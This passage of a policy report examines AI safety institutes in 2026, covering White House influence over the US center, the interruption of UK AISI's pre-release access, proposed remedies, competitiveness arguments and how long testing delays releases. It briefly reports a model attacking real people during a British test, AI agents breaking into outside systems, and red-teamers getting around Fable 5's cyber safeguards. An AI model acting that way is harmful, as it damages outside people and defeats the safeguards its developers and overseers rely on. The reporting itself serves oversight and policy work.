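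ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), which carries the Associated Press article, says that officials at the center were also recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources are two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics fear that politicians could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry, though the article gives no example of an altered finding. The informality is still a reason for concern, because an unwritten arrangement leaves little trace of who asked for a change.

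Other people quoted in the same report think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Events in June give this view some support, because keeping its distance had not given the center much influence. The government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models that month, and Transformer reports that the center appears to have tested the model only days earlier. Fall received a briefing on the model's technical abilities. But the decision resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the center's evaluation seems to have had little effect on it.

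Britain also shows that a tester can work closely with government leaders and keep publishing. Jade Leung was UK AISI's chief technology officer while advising the prime minister on AI, and Transformer credits the institute with more influence across government than its American counterpart has. The institute kept naming models and reporting embarrassing results, including its own security incident. But it has no better legal protection than the US center, and it publishes freely because ministers have let it, so a new minister could stop it.

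The American arrangement looks worse because secrecy has grown along with White House control. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, declined to hand over key documents about the voluntary testing framework. The office had reached an agreement in September with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), a critique from a legal policy institute, argued in June that the administration's cuts to agencies and openness to outside interests undermined trust in its oversight. By November the American center had a closer relationship with the White House but still lacked a permanent director and a larger allocation.

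### How UK AISI lost access in autumn 2026

The same White House office set off the most serious interruption of UK AISI's work. It began on 1 September, when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, which UK AISI had not tested. The model had relaxed safeguards, and only approved partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for securing important software, could use it. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, drawing on the *Financial Times*, reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, and that similar American organizations did get access.

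Anthropic announced that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". It added that it was working with the American government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the decision caused concern in Whitehall and inside the institute.

Anthropic's reference to the American government, and what emerged later in the month, suggest that Washington was behind the institute's treatment. None of the reports supports the idea that Anthropic was punishing the institute, although the launch came five weeks after the British test in which Mythos 5 had attacked real people.

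People outside government drew opposite lessons. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex, who said an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and wanted mandatory independent testing. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, blamed British regulation of online speech and suggested Britain might get software earlier if it stopped leading the world in censorship. The article also argued for waiting until the next launch to judge whether skipping the tests was a policy or a single decision, since UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days before.

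On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Trump met Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, at the United Nations in New York. Two days later, *Politico* reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the American government had tested them. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

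The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told *Politico* that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. The official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

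The official's account seems inconsistent with the test of GPT-6 Astra earlier that month. Either American agencies had already finished with Astra, or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

The security argument has some merit. A government that learns of a powerful hacking model has good reason to repair its own networks before more people use the model, and UK AISI had let AI agents loose on the internet in July. But neither Kelly nor Stan reports that American officials raised that incident. The policy also had an odd result when Opus 5.5 went on general sale, since British customers could use a model that British government testers had missed the chance to examine first. The institute could then try the public version, but it had lost time and the more revealing access that developers give to testers.

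The White House's request was not binding, but the companies had reason to take it seriously, because Anthropic had already learned that the government could turn a request into an order within days. On 12 June the Commerce Department had sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells a company that it now needs a license to export a particular item. The letter covered the transfer of Mythos and Fable to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) calls this extension of export controls to AI models and access to them unprecedented. Officials later worked with Anthropic to reopen access.

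Members of the U.S. Senate (2026) anticipated this kind of uncertainty. In August, before the trouble over Mythos 5.1, they wrote to the administration and asked it to explain, within 30 days, its policy on limiting access to models. They wanted an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. They also wanted Congress to put the rules for evaluating frontier models into law, so that companies and their customers would know what to expect.

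The British interruption ended informally, as it had begun. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request and that developers could again share models with UK AISI before release. A Reuters report in the *Straits Times* presented the change as a softer American line on international AI safety work. On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents. None of this explains the reversal, and the administration gave Reuters no immediate comment.

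Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the *Politico* and *Telegraph* reports. It was longer for Anthropic's models, because Mythos 5.1 had come out on 1 September, 40 days before the news of the reversal. Access did resume in practice, since UK AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. But the administration could make the same request again, and nothing public suggests that it promised Britain not to.

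### Would the proposed remedies work?

Most proposed remedies address only one kind of dependence. Mingyan Liu's plan for the Federation of American Scientists, for example, would have federally funded research centers do the technical assessment behind the NSA's decisions. The plan names MITRE, Lincoln Laboratory, the Institute for Defense Analyses, and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. These centers operate under agreements that restrict outside work, so they don't need to please AI developers.

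The centers do have reason to please the government. Liu proposes that the Defense Department designate the assessors, and several of the centers already work for the agencies whose judgment they would check. A center that found the NSA's threshold badly wrong would be criticizing an important client. The plan would still be an improvement because a second team could catch an honest mistake, though it would not have helped UK AISI in September. Liu models the plan on how federal agencies already authorize cloud services after an outside assessment.

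The Federation of American Scientists' other proposal deals with companies that choose their own auditors. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse between developers and private evaluators. It would accredit auditors against minimum standards and collect voluntary fees from developers. It would also assign an auditor to each audit, so evaluators would no longer need to stay on good terms with a developer to win the next job.

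Good evidence for this idea comes from pollution auditing. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment that tested a similar change in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there usually chose and paid their auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other teams recheck some of the readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution.

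The clearinghouse's weak point is that developers can choose whether to take part. The Gujarat factories were legally required to submit to an audit, but a developer that disliked its assigned auditor could leave the American scheme. The clearinghouse would also answer to the federal government. Garcia and Siegel Singh acknowledge this danger, and argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. They see private auditors under public supervision as a partial answer, because a president would find it harder to silence several firms than one small office. Pressure on the body that accredits and assigns those firms could still affect all of them.

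The most direct proposal for the US center is the AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before the House in summer 2026. It would write the center's role into law and commission a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Transformer argues that this would help protect the center from politics and attract staff. The bill would make the center harder to abolish, but abolition hasn't been the problem. A duty to publish each assessment by a fixed date would do more to address what happened in June. An assessment could be kept secret only if a named official gave written reasons.

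None of these American plans protects a British tester from an American president. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI should rely less on early access and do more work that needs nobody's permission, such as research on identifying AI agents and tracing what they do. The institute can also test models whose weights anyone can download, as it did with Kimi K3 in July. Those models are mostly Chinese and some months behind, so the institute would be studying older risks while it waited for the newest American models.

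## What is the argument that safety institutes harm competitiveness?

Many critics of AI safety institutes, most of them American, argue that an institute slows or burdens its own country's AI developers and so helps foreign rivals, especially those in China. These critics also doubt that the institutes' testing is worthwhile, and plans to make the institutes stronger or more independent depend on it being so.

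Few critics set out the whole argument, and many were attacking AI regulation in general. In its strongest form, the argument has five premises:

1. Testing burdens the domestic developers whose models an institute examines.
2. The burden is heavy enough to slow these developers or keep new ones out of the market, or it will be once voluntary tests become binding rules.
3. Developers in rival countries carry no comparable burden.
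4. Testing gives domestic developers nothing in return that makes up for it.
5. Rivals therefore gain ground, and this matters because the country that leads in AI gets lasting economic and military advantages.

The argument works only if all its premises hold, so showing that testing burdens developers is not enough. If every country imposed the same burden, nobody would gain an advantage, and if testing won customers' trust, it could even help the developers who went through it.

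Testing costs developers money, takes up engineers' time, and can delay a release. Critics add that it can expose trade secrets or a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that anyone could copy to run it. They also argue that testing favors large companies over small ones and that voluntary testing tends to become mandatory.

### What the critics said

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas made the fullest case against the American institute. In July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee considered the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have written the institute into law. Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, filed an amendment to replace the whole bill, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024). MeriTalk quotes his complaint that the bill "codifies a radical AI Safety Institute". The committee approved the bill anyway, but Congress never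 passed it.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI* gives Cruz's opening statement in full. He credited light regulation of the early internet with helping the American economy become nearly 50% larger than the European Union's within three decades, and said the committee was now following Europe. He called the existential dangers of AI "all theoretical" and said China was happy to let Congress "do the work of handicapping the American AI industry", a line that Nextgov's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024) also reports. The comparison with Europe is weak evidence that an institute would harm competitiveness, because the two economies differ in many ways besides their technology rules and the bill placed no new requirement on companies.

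That November, Cruz criticized the institute's British ties in a letter to the attorney general, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). He called UK AISI the United Kingdom's "AI regulator". He objected to the April 2024 agreement to coordinate testing, which the Biden administration had not shown to Congress, and to the British institute's plan for an office in San Francisco. He also argued that a British research nonprofit hosting a conference with the institute should have registered as a foreign agent. He wrote that such ties would "set the U.S. behind China in the race to lead AI innovation".

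Cruz wrongly called the institute a regulator. A British government paper he cited states that the institute "is not a regulator". To support the claim about China, he cited an opinion article and a news report of experts' warnings. He did not name any model that testing had delayed.

Vice President JD Vance made the best-known version of this argument at the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, in a speech excerpted in The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. He warned that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry". He also said that the companies asking for strict rules were often those that already led the market. *Take JD Vance's AI Speech Literally*, an admiring article in the newsletter From the New World, quotes that passage at length.

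These passages are about regulation, and a voluntary test isn't regulation. Hodges (2025) notes in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* that Vance also said he didn't mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window". The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, links regulation to foreign rivals more clearly in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, arguing that autocratic governments would fill the void if rules weakened Western technology companies.

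The objection had its clearest effect in May 2026. President Trump was about to sign an order that would have let companies offer new models for government testing up to 90 days before release. He postponed it after speaking with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, his former AI adviser, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump said that America was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". The order he signed on 2 June allowed only 30 days. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) said that Sacks had secured the shorter period and kept the process voluntary when others wanted it mandatory.

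Think-tank critics in 2026 worried more about what government testing might become. On the day of the order, Kristian Stout praised it for rejecting licenses but warned that a review based on classified benchmarks could "grow teeth later" (International Center for Law & Economics, *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, 2026). In July, Londoño argued in the libertarian Cato Institute's *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) that the supposedly voluntary system had already become "a licensing system in disguise".

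That summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into outside systems, changed the debate but did not end it. In the Cato Institute's *Cato's Londoño* (2026), a release of 11 August, Londoño asked how the public could know that models were under control if the government kept both its tests and their results secret. That objection supports more open testing as much as it supports less testing. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*, cites Reuters reports of remarks by two American politicians that September. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country could not halt AI development without losing its edge over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies to answer for what they create, but also thought it important to stay ahead. A halt would delay development far more than a test would, so Johnson's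 point is weak evidence that the institutes harm competitiveness.

| Critic | Target | Premises the critic relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Cruz, 2024 | The bill on the American institute, and its British ties | Rules will slow developers and shut out new ones; the dangers are theoretical, so there is little in return; China gains |
| Vance, 2025 | Strict regulation | Rules slow developers and protect large companies; American leadership matters |
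| R Street Institute, 2025 | European-style regulation | Rules weaken Western companies; autocratic rivals gain |
| Trump, May 2026 | Voluntary review of up to 90 days | Review slows developers; the lead over China matters |
| Stout, June 2026 | Voluntary review of up to 30 days | Review will harden and favor large companies; each new model adds little risk, so there is little in return |
| Londoño, July 2026 | The White House's handling of frontier models | Tests are already compulsory in practice; the uncertainty hurts American companies |

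Of these critics, Cruz came closest to making the whole argument. The White House has since given a reason why losing the lead would matter. According to its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, whoever builds the largest AI ecosystem "will set the global standards and reap the economic and security rewards". That may be true of a large, lasting lead, but it is less obvious for a lead of a few weeks.

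### Trade secrets and model weights

The worry about secrets mostly concerns foreign testers. From the New World argues that the United States should open its companies' algorithms and data only to foreign governments that want to help American AI. UK AISI already gets some access of this kind when it tests models before release. A rival that obtained a model's private reasoning could use it to train a cheaper imitation, and a version with its safeguards turned off would be valuable to criminals. Each additional organization with access is also another target for spies.

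The best reply is that developers control what they hand over. Testers can do most of their work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A developer that distrusts a tester's security can refuse. Companies can also limit what testers publish. Anthropic removed evidence from a report by METR, a private evaluator, because the evidence might have helped other developers.

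This reply is weaker when a company's interests differ from its country's. A company might be willing to show British testers something that American officials would rather keep in the United States, and the White House's request in September 2026 to withhold models from UK AISI followed similar reasoning. But the official who explained the request spoke of securing American systems first and did not accuse the institute of leaking anything.

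Neither Cruz nor the newsletter names a case in which an institute leaked a developer's secrets. UK AISI had a serious security failure in July 2026, but it involved agents attacking outside people and projects, and no company secrets are known to have been lost. The incident still showed that a government tester can lose control of what runs on its systems, which is a fair reason to give testers no more access than a test needs.

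### Advantage to large companies

Cruz described regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the companies it oversees. In this account, wealthy AI companies exaggerate how dangerous their products are, place former employees in government to write rules that protect them from smaller competitors, and then applaud the new agency.

Economists make a simpler version of the argument that doesn't assume a conspiracy. The American Enterprise Institute's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI can afford checks before release much more easily than a start-up can. Stout likewise feared a bottleneck that only the richest companies could get through.

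From the New World compares the AI companies' lobbying to that of Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX, who sought regulation of his own industry and invested in Anthropic. His investment is weak evidence that an institute served Anthropic's interests.

An institute without legal powers can't keep anyone out of the market. Most start-ups build products on somebody else's model and never face a test. Axios reported that Sacks secured agreement that the June order would apply only to advanced models. Small companies may save money, because they can use free test software such as UK AISI's Inspect instead of writing their own.

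Staff do move between companies and institutes, as Cruz complained. But the White House removed one director of the US center after four days, reportedly in part out of hostility to Anthropic, the director's former employer. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic controlled the center.

The capture claim better fits the White House's own testing process, which uses an unpublished framework and hand-picked "trusted partners". The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, warned in *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach* that such cooperation could become "industrial policy by another name". Publishing the framework and the criteria for choosing partners would remove much of the partners' advantage without ending the tests.

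### From voluntary tests to binding rules

Critics who expect voluntary tests to become compulsory can point to officials who have considered requiring them. According to the advocacy group Encode AI, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said in May 2026 that the government might want models "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* notes that the technology industry and others in the White House resisted the idea.

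Trump's executive order ruled out compulsory licenses. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump White House, still said it was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime", according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*.

Ten days later, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic shut them down. The Institute for Law & AI called this a "de facto licensing regime". Londoño objects that outsiders did not know what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Anthropic had to negotiate in private to have the controls lifted. Londoño dislikes how the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, but notes that the agency must at least decide on technical grounds and follow an established process.

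He also concludes that companies that refuse the tests will probably face retaliation. His own account gives little support for this, because Anthropic said it had tested the model with officials and received assurances that it was safe. Cooperating did not protect the company, but that doesn't show that testing led to the controls, which the government could have imposed on an untested model.

Stout's precedent comes from the 1990s, when the American government promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption device designed to let the authorities listen in, and restricted exports of strong encryption. He argues that rules made in the name of security can protect large companies and slow innovation long before anyone admits it. But the Clipper Chip failed, and the government later relaxed the export rules under pressure from industry, so such burdens can also shrink.

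*How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) examines two other cases. One is NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which began in 2014 as voluntary guidance. In 2016, officials reorganized the yearly security audits of federal agencies around it. In 2017, a presidential order required agencies to use it, and agencies that used it poorly risked cuts to their technology budgets. The framework then spread through government contracts, and Ohio and several other states gave companies that followed such standards a defense against lawsuits over data breaches. It is still voluntary for private infrastructure companies as a whole.

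By contrast, President Obama failed to get Congress to turn the voluntary principles of his 2012 Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights into law. Industry and consumer groups both attacked a 2015 draft bill, and no member of Congress sponsored it. Liu attributes the difference to the government's power as a customer, which let it set terms for agencies and contractors but not for Google or Facebook.

AI companies want federal contracts, so their voluntary tests could become binding in the same way. Liu would welcome that, and calls the June order "a poor place to stop". The critics are right that some supporters of voluntary tests hope to make them binding.

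Other supporters see the tests as a way to avoid licensing. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in May 2026 that the US center's existing tests could meet the government's needs without coercive power. It cited a proposal by Ball and Kevin Frazier that companies share models with new abilities a few weeks before release. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner made a similar case. This reasoning is plausible because officials who can already examine a model have less need for licensing to learn what it can do.

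So far, no country appears to have turned an institute's voluntary tests into a legal condition of release. Britain has tested models since 2023 without passing such a law. South Korea passed its AI Basic Act a month after its institute opened, too soon for the institute's tests to have caused it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before any institute existed. In September 2026, after a summer of alarming incidents, Trump asked American companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to ABC News. This record covers only three years, though, and the controls on Anthropic show that a government can stop a release without a law on testing.

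### The burden on Chinese developers

American and British institutes can test a Chinese model before release only if its developer agrees. Chinese advisers have also rejected calls from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down. "Development is paramount," Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao also wanted regulation to focus on making AI trustworthy. He was arguing against a slowdown, which is different from arguing against tests.

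China also requires its developers to pass a security assessment and register their services before launch, while an American company can decline to work with the US center and still release its model. By that measure, Chinese developers face the heavier legal burden.

The comparison is less favorable to the institutes given what each check covers. Much of the Chinese review concerns political content, so it may do little to slow work on a model's underlying abilities. It applies to services for the public in China, so it need not delay a model that a company offers for download abroad. American developers who cooperate with an institute go through tests for hacking and weapons risks that their Chinese rivals can skip.

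The US center's reports on DeepSeek and Kimi put some pressure on Chinese developers after they release a model, by giving potential customers reasons to avoid it. Whether the two systems together favor China depends on how long each takes and what it costs, and the critics give no figures for either.

### Where industry stood

The companies that testing is said to harm have repeatedly asked for more of it. In October 2024, more than 60 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, urged the leaders of Congress to put the American institute into law. They signed a letter organized by a technology trade association and an advocacy group (ITI and ARI, 2024). The signatories argued that having an institute would help the United States compete, and that without one it would "risk letting other countries write the rules". Many of the same organizations had made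 a similar request to two congressional committees in July.

OpenAI went further on 2 June 2026, when its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* asked Congress to make the US center permanent, with more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once the center was ready, developers would have to let it evaluate the most capable models before release. The center could recommend changes but not block a model, and a developer could release the model if the center missed its deadline. A federal law would also replace state laws on the same risks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spent that week in Washington asking for more testing money and arguing against requiring government approval, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*.

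Some of Trump's advisers agreed that testing AI models needs funding. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing that recruiting skilled people to test models "does require resources", FedScoop reports.

Industry's support counts against the simplest form of the objection, since companies rarely lobby for a body they expect to seriously harm them. That support alone doesn't refute the capture claim, because a large company might accept a burden that hurts its smaller competitors more. But critics can't treat industry's opposition as proof that testing is harmful and its support as proof of capture, because then no position industry took could count against them. If the capture claim were true, we should at least see small companies objecting and large ones asking for rules only they can afford to follow.

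The 2024 letter doesn't fit that pattern well. Its signatories included smaller AI companies such as Clarifai and Cohere, the open-model platform Hugging Face and the nonprofit EleutherAI, none of which would gain from a barrier around OpenAI. However, signing carried little risk, because the bills would have created a body with no power over the signatories. The largest companies also disagreed with each other in May 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI favored voluntary vetting, while Musk and Zuckerberg joined the last-minute push against the executive order, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Yet Zuckerberg's Meta had signed the 2024 letter, and Musk's xAI had agreed to testing by the US center only two weeks earlier.

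OpenAI's requests in 2026 deserve more suspicion. In September it asked for mandatory national rules, and The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* pointed out that a well-resourced developer already did everything on OpenAI's list. The article called such rules "a compliance floor that a large company steps over" and said a smaller company would have to build a department to reach it. OpenAI's June plan would limit the damage to start-ups by covering only the most capable models and setting a deadline for tests. But it would also bar federal agencies from using frontier models that had not gone through a recognized safety evaluation, so a new developer could lose government customers to OpenAI while waiting for its evaluation.

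## How much does testing before release delay or cost developers?

So far, developers have hardly had to wait for institutes. The tests whose length is public took between three working days and about eight days. No public evidence shows that a developer postponed a launch just to let an institute finish. The closest to an exception is GPT-5.6, which the US government asked OpenAI to hold back for about two weeks in summer 2026 while the US center tested it. No developer has published how much money or staff time institute tests take.

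### How long the institutes had

The blogger miclchen used an AI model and spot checks to compile the fullest public list of testing times, *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. It quotes system cards, the long reports developers publish with new models. It omits tests whose length nobody disclosed, so the cases may not be typical. The last two rows of the table come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and from Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on GPT-5.6.

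| Model | Public release | Tester | Known testing time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | Under a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | US center | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | US center | One week |
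| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | UK AISI | A few hours plus about two days on its cyber safeguards, and still testing at release |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | US center | Not published |

The testers could have used more time. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks, and all the institute tests with a published length were much shorter. METR, a private evaluator, got three weeks for GPT-5 in 2025. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, write that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time.

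When testing conflicted with a launch date, developers usually kept the date. Apollo Research, another private evaluator, received an early version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before its launch. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop, and Anthropic released the model anyway. UK AISI's red-teamers found a first way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards within hours and extended it to multi-step tasks in about two more days. They called these interim results from "a compressed testing window". Anthropic launched the model while they were still testing it, and in September it launched Mythos 5.1 without any British test.

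### What developers would spend anyway

An institute's test burdens a developer only with work the company wouldn't have done anyway. For Fable 5, Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. To test whether the model could help with a biological attack, it set up five teams of three people, each with a biologist, an operations expert and someone skilled at using language models. In a similar trial with ten chemists, seven used the model and three had only the internet. A public contest to break a similar set of safeguards on an older model drew about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of effort. Trajectory Labs, a private firm, needed five days just to adapt a single jailbreak to the launch version of the safeguards.

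Compared with all this, a few days of British red-teaming adds little. OpenAI's own checks can also delay a model. GPT-6 Astra had to go through what OpenAI calls a "blocking alignment evaluation process" before staff could use it internally.

Developers can also cut their own tests short. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* cites a 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was giving testers a few days for evaluations that had once taken weeks or months. The account is second-hand, but it fits the shrinking windows in the table. If competition is already shortening companies' own tests, an institute that can only request testing time probably has little chance of getting much.

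Estimates of how much staff time testing takes are mostly guesswork. During the GPT-5.6 tests, OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to stay and answer questions, but Axios's source didn't say how many. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) mentions "thousands of hours" of red-teaming on Fable's safeguards. That total includes work by the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff, so it doesn't show how much of the company's staff time went to testing by the institutes.

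If ten engineers who each cost a company $1 million a year spent two weeks doing nothing but helping an institute, their time would cost roughly $385,000. That is trivial for OpenAI, so if testing seriously harms a large developer, it does so through delay.

### What a 30-day delay is worth

If testing delayed every new American frontier model by 30 days, the most that Executive Order 14409 allows for government review, the delay would equal about 1.2 points of progress on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. This assumes that the best score rises by 14 points a year, the rate Epoch AI gave in September 2026 (14 × 30/365 ≈ 1.2).

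In the same data, which run to mid-August, the best American model was Fable 5 at 162.5 and the best Chinese model was Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 157.3. That gap of 5.2 points equals about four and a half months of progress. The lead is nearly the same when measured by release dates, since an American model first beat Kimi K3's score in early March, 133 days before Kimi K3 came out. A 30-day delay would therefore use up a little under a quarter of the American lead. That loss is real but too small to erase the lead on its own, and it is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, since the 90% interval for Fable 5 alone runs from 159.3 to 165.8.

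The delay would matter more to a single company than to the United States. In August, OpenAI's best model was 0.8 points behind Fable 5, so a month's delay could decide which of the two led. Between October 2025 and June 2026, a new model took the top score six times, about once every 41 days. A developer delayed by 30 days could miss most of its time in the lead. If its American rivals faced the same delay, though, their order wouldn't change. The United States would also lose nothing when one American company overtook another.

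These gaps change quickly. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. Within about a week, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly caught up. Progress may also be speeding up. If the index rose twice as fast, it would gain about 2.3 points in 30 days.

If testing delays each release by 30 days but the developer keeps training its next model in the meantime, the lag stays at 30 days from one release to the next. It grows only if testing stops the company from starting new work, or if each test takes longer than the one before.

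### Why testing alongside other work costs less

The 30-day example also assumes that everything else is finished when the test begins. Usually it isn't, because the developer is still training safeguards, running its own evaluations and preparing computers for the launch. Let *r* be the number of days this other work still needs, *s* the number of days until the institute gets the model, and *t* the length of the test. The test then delays the release by

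max(0, *s* + *t* − *r*).

If the other work before launch takes 21 days and an institute gets the model after 7 days, an 8-day test ends on day 15 and doesn't delay the launch. A test of 20 business days (28 calendar days) would end on day 35 and delay the launch by two weeks, which is worth about half a point on the index. The test can also find a flaw that takes time to fix, but that delay comes from the flaw rather than the test.

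Developers already let outsiders test some early versions of their systems. American and British testers tried several early versions of the filters that Anthropic built for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and reported weaknesses before and after release. OpenAI has given outside evaluators early versions of its models since GPT-4. An early version may differ from the one the public gets, so a sensible compromise is to run the long tests early and repeat a few of them on the final model.

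### Who caused the delays of 2026?

The longest known delays of 2026 didn't come from institutes acting on their own.

| Case | Length | Who decided | Known part played by an institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline in June | 19 days for Fable 5 | Commerce Department | Tests before launch, no known part in the order |
| GPT-5.6, limited release in June | About two weeks | OpenAI, at the government's request | The US center ran the tests |
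| GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved in September | Planned for October; a later model came out in November | OpenAI | None |
| Anthropic's next model, training delayed in November | At least six weeks | Anthropic | None |

The first case is the Commerce Department's export controls of 12 June, which led Anthropic to shut down its Mythos and Fable models. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the department lifted the controls on 30 June and that Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day. Anthropic believed the government had acted on a report of a narrow jailbreak, and said that other public models could find the same software flaws without a jailbreak. The company had reason to play down the danger, but no public evidence links the order to a bad test result from the US center or UK AISI. Customers already had access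 to the models, so the order harmed Anthropic more through lost sales and disruption than through lost progress.

It is harder to say who was responsible for the delay to GPT-5.6. In late June the administration asked OpenAI to limit the first release. About 20 partners got access, and Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving it "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). Altman hoped to release the model publicly a couple of weeks later, and OpenAI did so on 9 July. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* calls the arrangement the first of its kind for an American frontier model. A White House official, however, told Axios that the company needed no permission and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

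The US center was therefore responsible for at most about two weeks of delay, or half a point on the index, and probably less. The center ran the tests, but political officials had asked for the limits and approved the customers. Without a testing body, those officials might have allowed the release sooner, or they might have delayed it longer because nobody in government could tell them whether the model was safe. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the order against Anthropic, so some of the testing may have overlapped with other preparations.

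Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 a week after GPT-5.6 reached the public. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report reposted by ChinaTechNews, quotes David Sacks as responding, "This is how you lose the AI race." The timing doesn't support Sacks very well, since GPT-5.6 still came out first. Its best version also scored 3.7 points higher on the index, a lead of about three months.

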